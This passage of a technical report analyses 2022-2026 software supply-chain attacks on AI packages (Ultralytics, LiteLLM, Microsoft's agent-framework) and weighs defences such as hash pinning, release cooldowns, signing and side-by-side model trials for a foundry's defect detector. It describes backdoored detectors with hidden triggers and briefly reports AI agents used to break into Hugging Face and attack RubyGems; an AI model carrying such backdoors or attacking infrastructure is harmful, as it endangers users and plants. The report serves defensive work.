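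The torchtriton attack on PyTorch's preliminary builds in December 2022 used dependency confusion, so the attacker did not have to break into any system. The malicious package was available from 25 December until 30 December, when the PyTorch team learned of it. The team then renamed the dependency and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI. The malicious code ran only if a program imported the package. It collected files including the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

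The foundry's container runs the detector with ONNX Runtime and doesn't include PyTorch, so this attack would not have affected it. The integrator's training workstation would have been at risk only if the engineer had used pip on Linux to install a preliminary build, and a routine inspection job gives little reason to do that.

In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO library that the foundry's engineer may well use for training. When an outsider proposed a change to the project on GitHub, an automatic process inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a command. The attacker could therefore run commands on the build server by putting them in a branch name, and used this to add a cryptocurrency miner to the finished package. The miner did not appear in the source code on GitHub.

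The first malicious version was on PyPI for about twelve hours. Users noticed that their processors were running at full load. The maintainers then released a version that was supposed to be safe, but they had not yet found the cause, and this version also contained the miner. It was available for about an hour. Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions, using an access token that the project had not revoked. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week.

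Of the six incidents, this one was the most likely to reach the foundry's detector. An engineer who installed or updated the Ultralytics library during those hours would have put a miner on the training workstation. Some integrators also include the library in the container instead of exporting the detector to ONNX. If they had built the container during those hours without pinning the library's version, the build would have installed the miner, which would have started whenever the inspection program created the detector. With the miner using its processor, an edge device might not have finished analysing one housing before the next arrived.

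The detector's weights would have been unharmed, but only because the attacker wanted processor time.

### LiteLLM and the Trivy scanner, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package and server that lets a program use more than a hundred language-model services through one format. The foundry's detector doesn't use it, but a plant assistant might. The server is attractive to attackers because it can keep the access keys for all those services in one database.

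The attack began with Trivy, one of the scanners that Kapelinski and colleagues used to check container images for vulnerabilities. According to Akamai, the attackers stole an access token through a misconfigured GitHub process that used the same risky trigger as Ultralytics. Three weeks later, on 19 March, they used the token to change 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports 75 of 76 tags and adds that a malicious Trivy release also reached Docker registries. Projects that requested the component by tag ran the attackers' code, which collected the passwords available during the build.

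LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process. The code looked for cloud passwords, SSH keys and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's server module. Version 1.82.8 also contained a path file that ran the code whenever any Python program started on the machine.

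The path file also led to the attack's discovery. It started a new Python process, which executed the path file again and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer named McMahon traced his frozen machine to the newly installed package and published his findings.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the server. Its timeline also puts the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been blocked if LiteLLM were right.

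PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 152 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same length of time, so nearly half of all installs seem to have taken whatever version was newest. This estimate is rough because it compares a Tuesday around midday with an average over the whole week, and busy hours have more installs of every version.

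A plant assistant built without pinning LiteLLM's version could have picked up the malware. An assistant that used LiteLLM's official container image was safe because the company had pinned the packages in that image. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places the LiteLLM compromise in a campaign that also hit tools from the security company Checkmarx and JavaScript packages. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign reached telnyx, a package for a telephone service.

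### The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

By 20 July 2026 Hugging Face had confirmed that an attacker had used an AI agent to break in. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the method as a new variation on code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run input as code.

The risk to the foundry depends mainly on whether the intruder could change files that customers download. An intruder who only read internal data would not have affected the detector, but one who could replace a base model might have reached the engineer's workstation at the first download, or the edge device at its next start if the program fetches weights from the hub.

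A break-in at the hub is also more dangerous than a dishonest uploader in one respect, because an intruder with enough access could replace a model file and change the hash on its page to match. Only an engineer who had saved the hash before the intrusion could then detect the replacement.

### One pipeline and two poisoned layers, October 2026

In October 2026 an attacker used LiteLLM's official release pipeline to publish a malicious Python package and, seven minutes later, malicious container images. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake made five months earlier. Both authors work for LiteLLM, Jensen as its director of security.

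On 27 May someone at the company published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The company noticed, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it.

The agents needed that token to propose changes to code. But it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so it gave access to every repository. GitHub also treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub did not ask for another login before sensitive changes. The attacker then ran build jobs that collected two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those jobs minutes later.

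The attacker had several identities, and so could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. This failed at first because LiteLLM let very few people approve changes to its release repository. On 21 October the attacker stopped trying to avoid notice and used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The attacker then pointed the pipeline at a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by the hyphen.

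LiteLLM's release process should have been another obstacle, because a release normally needed approval from a special account that works only on a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably only made the attack harder to notice.

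The times below come mainly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The time for GitHub's container registry comes from PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of LiteLLM's first report.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker switches off the protection and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
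| 11:46 | Container images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 13:51 | LiteLLM finishes removing the malicious images from GitHub's registry |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed or corrected the tags on Docker Hub |

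The outside report came 27 minutes after the upload, but Jensen and Wang say LiteLLM learned of the malicious release only shortly before 13:00 (6:00 a.m. in California). The images stayed up longer than the package partly because the company had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the package with LiteLLM's public source code. The attacker had added a line to the build settings that copied three files into the package. No public commit of LiteLLM contains those files. The release also didn't match its public tag, where the source code gives the version as 1.108.0.

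As in March, the malware ran whenever any Python program started. One part collected passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials, the keys in LiteLLM's database, and access tokens for Hugging Face and Docker registries. Another part, on Linux and macOS, was a remote-control program that contacted the attacker every hour for new code to run. pip is itself a Python program, so using it to install a clean version of the package over the bad one would start the malware again. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files first.

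The malicious images were tagged v1.107.0, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". A plant that used one of those last three tags could have received the malware without choosing the new version. An integrator could have received it at build time by using the image as a base, and an edge device at start-up by pulling the image by tag. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but in October it came from the same pipeline as the package, and LiteLLM acknowledges that this pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Only customers with the private enterprise version were unaffected.

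The foundry's risk from the LiteLLM compromise would have been mostly indirect. Its detector doesn't contain LiteLLM, but the integrator may have used LiteLLM for something else, such as a coding assistant, on the workstation it uses for the detector. The malware could then have stolen the password for the foundry's container registry. With that password, an attacker could replace the detector's image, and an edge device that pulls by tag would run the replacement after its next restart. No public report describes stolen credentials being used this way in a plant.

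### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that PyPI had quarantined both by the next day and that it was unclear how the attacker had got permission to publish. Security companies analysed the two versions, but the article does not say who first noticed them or exactly how long they were available.

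Each version contained a path file, so the code ran every time Python started. It collected passwords and tokens, including those for Hugging Face, and looked especially for access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On an Azure machine, it also requested new access tokens from Azure. A victim who changed every stored password could therefore still have been exposed, because the attacker might hold tokens that had never been stored.

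The foundry's detector would not have been affected because it contains no agent. An assistant built with agent-framework could have been infected during the build, and the theft could have begun then too, as soon as a later line in the build file started Python. The build machine is a better target than the edge device because it normally has internet access and the passwords needed to publish the image. The plant's firewall may stop the edge device from sending anything out.

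### The chance of building at the wrong time

An integrator who rebuilds an assistant with the newest LiteLLM gets the malicious version only if the build takes place while that version is available. Let w be the length of this window and T the time between builds. If each build happens at a random moment in its period, and w is shorter than T, the probability is

p = w / T

The malicious package was on PyPI for 103 minutes in October. A plant that ran one build a day had a 7.2 per cent chance (103/1,440 minutes) of building during that time, and a plant that ran one build a week had a 1.0 per cent chance (103/10,080 minutes).

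| Source of LiteLLM | Length of window | One build a day | One build a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, March | 152 minutes | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| PyPI, October | 103 minutes | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| GitHub's container registry, October | 124 minutes | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Docker Hub, October | 153 minutes | 10.6% | 1.5% |

A plant that built from PyPI every day at random times throughout 2026 had about a 17 per cent chance of being hit in March, October or both.

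The calculation assumes that the build installs LiteLLM, that nobody has pinned its version, and that pip fetches a new copy instead of using a cached one. It also assumes that the package becomes unavailable everywhere once PyPI blocks it, but a company's own mirror of PyPI might keep supplying it for hours or days after that.

The assumption that builds run at random times matters most. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the October window as 13:39 to 15:23 German time. A German engineer who built once at a random moment between nine and five had a 21 per cent chance of hitting it. A colleague in California with the same office hours had no chance, and neither did a plant whose builds always run at two in the morning.

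The risk also rises with the number of builds. An integrator with many customers might run ten a day. If their times are independent, the chance that at least one falls in the October window is 1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰, or about 53 per cent. One infected build might be enough to steal a password that gives access to the other customers' images.

Rebuilding less often lowers the chance of infection but not the average time that a plant spends infected. If nobody reads the warnings and each infected image stays in use until the next build, a daily build has a 7.2 per cent chance of leaving the plant infected for one day, and a weekly build has a 1.0 per cent chance of leaving it infected for seven. The average is 103 minutes in both cases. The chance of infection matters more for password theft, which takes only moments. The time spent infected matters for a remote-control program that waits for commands.

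If the assistant's device pulls the "latest" image at every start, each restart counts as a build in this calculation, so restarting during one of these windows is also dangerous. A restart after a power cut in the early afternoon of 21 October could have brought the malware into a German plant without anyone building or approving anything.

### Which incidents would have reached the foundry

The last column applies to the foundry's detector unless it mentions the assistant.

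| Incident | Entry point | What the attacker altered, and for how long | What the code did | How people found it | Effect on the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | An unregistered name on PyPI | A dependency of PyTorch's preliminary builds, about 5 days | Copied files and SSH keys | Not clear; PyTorch learned of it on 30 December | None on the container; workstation only with a preliminary build |
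| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Unsafe build process on GitHub, later an unrevoked token | Four versions of the YOLO library; the first for about 12 hours | Mined cryptocurrency | Users noticed busy processors | Workstation at installation; edge device at start-up if the container includes the library |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Passwords stolen through the Trivy scanner | Two versions of the package, 2 hours 32 minutes | Stole passwords and keys | A fault in the malware froze a developer's computer | None on the detector; assistant at build time |
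| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Code injection by an AI agent | Altered models or libraries not established | Not established | Not established | At download or start-up, but only if the intruder changed a file that the foundry uses |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | An unrevoked key, then stolen GitHub tokens | Package for 103 minutes, images for up to 153 | Stole passwords and keys; allowed remote control | An outside researcher reported it after 27 minutes | None directly on the detector; assistant at build time or start-up |
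| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unknown | Two versions of the package, in quarantine by the next day | Stole passwords and requested new cloud tokens | Not clear | None on the detector; assistant at build time |

The assistant is more exposed than the detector because it depends on the software that attackers targeted in 2026. Packages such as LiteLLM connect to paid services, so the machines that run them hold valuable keys. NumPy and OpenCV, which the detector uses, are usually installed on machines with passwords too, so attackers may target them later.

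If the engineer had pinned a version before the malicious releases came out, these builds would not have included them. Pinning only the version number left a small gap, because PyPI let publishers add new files to old releases, and an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious one. In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. PyPI knew of no case where anyone had used the gap.

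### Attacks that nobody found

An outside researcher reported the malware in the October attack within half an hour, and there is no sign that a computer crash led to the discovery. This suggests that Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* goes too far when it argues that nobody would have noticed the March attack if the attackers had written better code.

But both packages were very popular, and security companies examine new versions of popular packages within minutes. A package with a few hundred industrial users attracts much less attention. An attacker could also write code that activates only on one company's machines, so a researcher who ran it elsewhere would see nothing unusual. Case reports can't show how often this happens, because they cover only the attacks that someone discovered.

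Even known attacks may take months to become public. Willison relays a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, in May 2026 and that nobody disclosed it at the time. The six incidents are also not a complete list. LiteLLM's incident page describes another attack in May 2026 that affected more than 170 JavaScript packages and two on PyPI, one of them the official package of the French AI company Mistral.

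### Who was harmed, and who is counting

Nobody knows how many organisations the LiteLLM attacks harmed. The security company Wiz put the October downloads at about 49,000, but PyTorchKR points out that this figure includes automatic copies by mirrors and build systems. PyPI's figure of 119,000 downloads for March has the same limitation.

The summary of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) says that malicious LiteLLM releases "may have exposed" credentials at an estimated 2,500 organizations in March, although the title states the exposure as fact. Exposed credentials do not always lead to a break-in, because their owners may change them before anyone uses them.

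The evidence that attackers used some of what they stole is firmer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that about four and a half hours after the October upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release, but companies have good reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, so some may have gone undisclosed. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, and a trial might produce better figures.

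Security vendors supply much of the public record, and they profit from alarm about these attacks. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared 18 minutes after PyPI had quarantined the October package. A banner on the site invites readers with a supply chain attack to call the sales team. Eight vendors published reports on agent-framework within about a day. Outsiders can still check the vendors' technical findings, since anyone with a copy of the package can see which files it contains, and Singh's description of the October malware agrees with the accounts of Upwind and Wiz. Estimates of the number of victims are much harder for outsiders to check, and vendors benefit commercially from higher ones.

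Maintainers have their own interests, as LiteLLM's 40 minutes show, and they also make honest mistakes during an investigation. LiteLLM first believed that the October attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server. Two days later, it published the account of the unrevoked key. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that some earlier statements were wrong. Articles from the first day still repeat those errors, so the maintainer's final report is a better source for a plant that wants to learn from an incident.

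Because the vendors sell package scanners, they also tend to examine packages, where a new file that runs at every Python start is easy to recognise once somebody looks. That examination would not reveal altered weights. The lack of backdoored weights in the five package incidents is therefore only weak evidence about how often anyone tampers with models. It is better evidence about those attackers' aims, since passwords and processor time are easy to turn into money.

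The package attacks could still lead to altered models later, because the October and November malware collected Hugging Face tokens. If one of those tokens allowed uploads to an integrator's account, a thief could replace the foundry's fine-tuned detector there. The new file would have the same name and come from the same account, and a device that fetched the latest version would load it at the next start.

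## Which defences have been tested and what gets past them

A lockfile with hashes would have kept the malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework releases of 2026 out of the foundry's assistant, unless the integrator had updated the lockfile while one of them was available. It would not have stopped a backdoor in the base model. Each of the other defences covers only part of the build.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares plants with and without a given defence. Most of the evidence comes from asking which defences would have stopped a known attack. This method favours defences against attacks that people discover quickly.

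### Pinning by hash

To pin a build's dependencies, an engineer records the hash of every package, the digest of the base image and the revision of the base model, and the build stops if anything differs. The best evidence for pinning comes from March 2026, when pinned packages protected LiteLLM's official container image, according to a company notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Exact version numbers were enough there because the attackers had published under new ones. A hash also protects against a file that is changed without a new version number.

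Pinning means a plant risks downloading a malicious release when it updates its pinned versions, instead of at every build. A plant that built daily with the newest LiteLLM had a 7.2 per cent chance of getting the October malware. With a lockfile updated once a month, the chance would have been 0.24 per cent (103/43,200 minutes).

The main drawback is that somebody has to keep the lockfile up to date, and it is also easy to get wrong. PyPI warns that pip freeze, which lists the installed packages, does not produce a real lockfile because the list contains versions but no hashes. The tools that run the build need pinning too. PyPI advises projects to request GitHub components by commit, which identifies one exact revision, rather than by tag. A project that had done this with Trivy's component would have kept using the same revision when the attackers moved the tags.

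Pinning does not protect against a component that was already malicious when the engineer pinned it, as with the old Debian images that contain the XZ backdoor. It also does not cover anything the program downloads while it runs.

### Waiting before accepting a release

An installer can ignore every file less than a few days old, a rule known as a *dependency cooldown*. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for this in 2025 because, in Willison's summary, people usually spot an attack on a popular package within a few hours. Most known cases fit this pattern. The Ultralytics times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) and the March 2026 times from PyPI.

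| Malicious release | Time until discovery, removal or quarantine | Would a one-day wait have avoided it? | Would a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | No | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | 12 hours 24 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.42 | 1 hour | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes |
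| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, February 2024 | 34 days | No | No |

XZ Utils is the important exception. The attacker spent years gaining the maintainers' trust and hid the malicious code well, and a developer found it only after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. The table also leaves out attacks that nobody has found, so it can't show what share of attacks a short wait would stop.

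Datadog Security Labs expects some attackers to delay their malware until the waiting period ends. It also notes that code takes longer to discover if it does not run at installation.

Waiting also depends on other people installing new releases sooner. If everyone had waited three days, the developer whose frozen computer exposed the March attack on LiteLLM would not have installed the new version that day. Security companies would still examine new releases of popular packages, as they did in October, but a package with a few hundred industrial users depends more on those users to notice a problem.

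A waiting rule for models should count from the date of the revision, not the repository's creation date. The Mir2k account added its malicious template four days after uploading its first model, so a plant that accepted any repository older than three days could have downloaded the template within minutes of its being added.

### Waiting and patching

A wait delays urgent security fixes along with everything else. Suppose that n urgent fixes a year affect the assistant, that the integrator waits d days before accepting each one, and that on each of those days an attacker has a chance h of exploiting the flaw. The extra risk over a year is

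1 − (1 − h)ⁿᵈ

With four urgent fixes a year and a daily chance of 1 per cent, both of them guesses, the result for an assistant that the integrator rebuilds every day is:

| Waiting period | Chance of receiving one of the two malicious LiteLLM releases in 2026 | Extra risk from late fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0% |
| 1 day | 0% | 4% |
| 3 days | 0% | 11% |
| 7 days | 0% | 25% |

On these assumptions, a one-day wait is clearly worthwhile, but a week's wait does more harm than good. A longer wait would still help against an attack like torchtriton, which took days to find. An assistant rebuilt once a week had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of receiving a malicious LiteLLM release, so even a one-day wait would do more harm than good.

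The detector's edge device has no internet access and reads pictures from one camera, so an attacker can rarely reach a flaw in its packages. If h is 0.01 per cent, waiting a week adds only about 0.3 per cent to the yearly risk. A plant should therefore probably set different waiting periods for the two systems.

Common advice falls within this range. Datadog Security Labs calls twelve hours an aggressive minimum and a week the usual recommendation. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days by default because GitHub believes this covers most attacks without delaying updates too long.

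The usual way to reduce the conflict is to make an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for these fixes by default, and an engineer can also override the wait by hand for one package. This makes sense, but an attacker could exploit the rush to install a fix. According to PyTorchKR, LiteLLM planned to disclose a real vulnerability on 27 October, six days after the malicious release. If the attacker had waited until then, people rushing to install the fix might have installed the malicious version immediately.

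A narrower exception would accept only the exact version that the security notice recommends, and only after someone had reviewed the changes. Until then, the integrator can often switch off the vulnerable function or block access to it.

### An internal mirror and separate networks

A *mirror* is a server where the integrator keeps its own copies of packages, base images and models. If the build machine can reach the mirror but not PyPI or the hub, a stranger's package with a clashing name never gets into the build. The mirror also keeps a model available after the hub removes it.

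A mirror's protection comes from its approval step, and many mirrors don't have one. They fetch and save whatever a build requests, which makes builds faster but also lets malware in.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from cyber agencies in several countries, recommends storing outside training data on an isolated system, testing it there, and only then moving it to internal systems. An integrator could adopt a better routine by handling models and packages the same way, checking each file's age, hash and scan results. This takes little work for the detector's sixteen packages, but it could take one person a good part of each week for a plant assistant with a large language model and frequent updates.

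Network separation helps when something malicious gets past other defences. The build machine needs files from outside and the edge device needs a connection to the PLC, but no computer needs both. If only finished container images pass between the two networks, malware on the build machine can't reach the PLC directly, and malware in an image can't reach the internet.

The October malware needed the internet to send out stolen passwords and to receive new code. Singh found that it looked up the address of the attacker's server for receiving code in a file on GitHub. Both tasks would have failed on a device without outgoing connections. A rule that allowed connections only to GitHub would have let the malware read the address but not connect to the server.

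An integrator can split the build in the same way. One step downloads the packages on a machine that holds no passwords, and the next installs them without internet access. If a package contains code that steals passwords, there are none to steal during the download, and the code can't send any out during the installation.

Network separation makes remote maintenance and cloud retraining harder, and every exception made for them gives attackers a possible way in. It also doesn't stop sabotage that needs no outside commands, such as a backdoored detector or code that sends wrong signals to the PLC.

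### What a signature covers, step by step

Many open-source projects sign with Sigstore, a free service that spares them from keeping a signing key for years. The signer is usually the build service, not a person. For a container image it goes like this:

1. The build service computes the image's digest.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity to Sigstore, for example as one particular build process in one GitHub repository. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to this identity and expires after about ten minutes.
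3. The build service signs the digest with the private key, enters the signature in a public log, and throws the private key away.
4. The integrator, or the edge device, computes the digest of the image it received and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It confirms from the log that the signing happened before the certificate expired, and compares the signer's identity with the one it expected.

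The last comparison matters most and is easy to leave out. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name, so a verifier that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept an image from an attacker's account.

For Python packages, the build service signs the hash of each file. PyPI calls this a *publish attestation*. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, users can check it to see whether a release came through a Trusted Publisher, and which one.

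### Signing the detector

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models. A model usually consists of several files, so the signing tool hashes each file in the folder and signs a list of the file names and hashes. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary key pair or a company certificate. The verifier hashes the files again and compares the results with the list, so the check fails if the weights, the settings file or the label names have changed.

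An edge device that required the integrator's signature would not load a replacement detector from a thief who had only a stolen Hugging Face token. But according to PyTorchKR, the October malware collected key files as well as Hugging Face tokens. If the integrator's signing key had been an ordinary file on the infected workstation, the thief would have had that too. A key inside a hardware device that needs a button press for each signature is much harder to steal.

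The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends signing every saved copy of a model during training and verifying it before the next stage. At the foundry, this would mean signing the fine-tuned detector before and after conversion. Verification would then detect whether an attacker had swapped the file while it was stored on a shared disk. But a malicious package inside the training program could still alter the weights before the first signature.

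No published test seems to show how often model signing has stopped an attack. The reasoning behind it is sound, since it uses the same cryptography as package signing, but it detects only changes made after the model is signed.

### What the signatures showed in the Ultralytics attack

The Ultralytics attack was close to an experiment, because the attacker published two malicious versions through the project's own build process and two more with a stolen token.

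The first two packages had valid attestations, which the build process had produced and PyPI had verified. The attestations accurately recorded that the packages came from that process, but the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that the process used. Glenn Jocher, who leads the project, said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", but Socket reports that Woodruff corrected this.

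The two versions uploaded with a token had no attestations and no source code changes to explain a new release. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says this made them detectable. An installer that required attestations would have blocked these two, out of four malicious versions. The other two had attestations, which helped investigators rule out a stolen token and narrow the search to the source code and the build.

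The same check would have been less useful against LiteLLM's March malware, even though the attackers also uploaded it directly. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual.

### The signed malicious release of LiteLLM

By October, LiteLLM had much better defences. PyTorchKR lists a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing on PyPI, Docker Hub tags that can't be moved once set, and container images signed with cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. Jensen and Wang describe how the attacker pointed the real pipeline at other source code and let it run, so the attacker didn't have to forge any of this.

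The maintainers say their pipeline signed the release. For the container images, this meant a cosign signature made with a key that LiteLLM stored itself and replaced two days later. The Python files probably had publish attestations, because LiteLLM was using Trusted Publishing, but the maintainers' statement doesn't confirm this.

A plant that followed the four steps above would still have installed the malicious image, because the digest matched, the signature was valid and the signer was LiteLLM, as expected. The fixed tags protected users who had already chosen an older version by its tag, but not those who pulled v1.107.0, which was a new tag, or "latest", which has to move to be useful.

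According to LiteLLM's incident page, the company has signed images using Sigstore's short-lived certificates instead of a stored key since November. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attack, which went through the real pipeline, because Sigstore would have issued that pipeline a certificate.

### SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a user can trust the record of a build. At build level 1, the producer supplies this record, called a provenance attestation. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so a developer can't simply write a false one. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own commands.

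SLSA build Level 3 should have blocked the route into Ultralytics, because it forbids one build from altering a cache that another build uses. It would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the attacker used stolen but valid accounts to give the build service instructions. SLSA also has levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change. However, the LiteLLM attacker held tokens for three accounts and could have posed as both reviewers.

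A detailed attestation might still have exposed the attack because, according to deps.dev, SLSA provenance links a package to its source code. If LiteLLM's attestation had named the repository that supplied the code, a verifier expecting BerriAI would have found Berri-AI and stopped. But LiteLLM builds from a separate release repository that fetches the code from elsewhere, and an attestation may name only the release repository, which was genuine.

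Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, a related format, cannot represent the history of a model, because a model can have several parents from different organisations and training is not repeatable. That seems slightly too strong for the foundry's detector, because an attestation can list the hashes of the base model, pictures, labels and training script. This list would let the integrator find affected customers after a warning, but the attestation can't show that those inputs produced the weights.

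### Reproducible container builds

To make a container build reproducible, the engineer pins every dependency, takes Linux packages from an archive of a fixed date, and replaces timestamps that would otherwise differ between builds. Two untampered computers that follow the same build file should then produce images with the same digest.

In the October release, LiteLLM 1.107.0, Singh found five files in the source package that differed from the public code. Four of the edits were harmless and also occur in genuine releases, and the fifth added the malware. A program that required identical files would have flagged both this release and the clean version before it, and users would soon have switched it off. Projects would have to remove the harmless differences before anyone could rely on the comparison.

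Comparing two builds also fails to detect malware that both builds take from the same source. If the lockfile includes the malicious LiteLLM package, two uncompromised computers will produce identical infected images. For the foundry, a second build therefore mainly protects against tampering at the integrator. It requires a second build machine, which should not share passwords or caches with the first, and some patience in tracking down stray differences.

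### Least privilege for the running container

A container should have only the rights that its program needs. The detector needs to read the camera, use the graphics chip and send one signal to the PLC. It does not need to run as root, write to its own program files, open the host's folders or contact any other machine.

In a tightly restricted detector container, the October malware would have found almost nothing to steal, except perhaps the camera's password. The same restrictions would help less with an assistant built on LiteLLM, because the server needs its database of access keys to work, and malware inside the server can read whatever the server can. The plant can at least give the server keys with a low spending limit.

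Setting up these restrictions takes an engineer a few hours, with more work whenever a new version needs another permission. They don't help if a flaw in the kernel or in Nvidia's toolkit lets malware escape the container. They also can't stop a compromised detector from reporting that a defective housing is sound, because the detector needs permission to report its results.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

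All the measures so far try to keep attackers out or limit what their code can do. A plant also needs to check the model's answers. Before an update, the integrator can run the old and new detectors on *held-out* pictures, which no training run has used, and look at any on which they disagree.

Suppose there are 300 cracked housings among the pictures. The new detector misses 14 that the old one finds, and finds 4 that the old one misses. If both were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either detector, and the new one would do this badly only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The foundry should keep the old one for now. This test takes little effort and catches bad labels, failed conversions and crude tampering.

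It does not normally reveal a trigger, because ordinary pictures seldom contain one. If a fraction q of ordinary pictures contains the trigger by chance, the probability that at least one of n test pictures contains it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one ordinary picture out of 10,000, a test with 2,000 pictures has an 18 per cent chance of including it at least once. The backdoor would show only if that picture also contained a crack, and the result would be a single miss that looks like an ordinary mistake. A chalk mark that only the attacker uses never appears in ordinary pictures, so testing more of them will not help. Jin and colleagues' backdoored network would have comfortably passed a test on ordinary pictures.

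An engineer can add pictures with chalk marks, stickers and patches of light. This is worth an afternoon's work, but there are far too many possible triggers to try them all.

### Running both models side by side

The foundry can also run the new detector on the line for two weeks while the old one still controls the pusher. At 5,000 housings a day, ten working days give 50,000 pictures. If the two detectors give different results for 0.5 per cent of them, somebody has to look at 25 housings a day.

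Unlike the held-out test, the two-week trial uses real production, so it can catch a trigger if the attacker uses it during that time. An inspector might notice that several of the disputed housings have the same chalk mark. A patient attacker would wait until the trial was over, which is a reason to keep the second detector running permanently.

The NCSC-NZ guidance recommends a similar approach called *ensemble methods*. Several models trained on different data work on the same problem, and a compromised one may stand out by giving different answers. The agencies concede that the extra effort may not be practical where the risk is low. The detectors should also come from unrelated base models.

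A side-by-side trial tests only the model's answers. If the new container includes malicious code, that code runs on the plant network during the trial, so the container needs the same restrictions as in production.

### Interlocks and checks that do not use the model

An *interlock* is a device that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the software's commands. At the foundry, a switch on the safety gate could cut power to the pusher whenever the gate is open. Neither a backdoored detector nor malware on the edge device could then make the pusher strike someone reaching inside.

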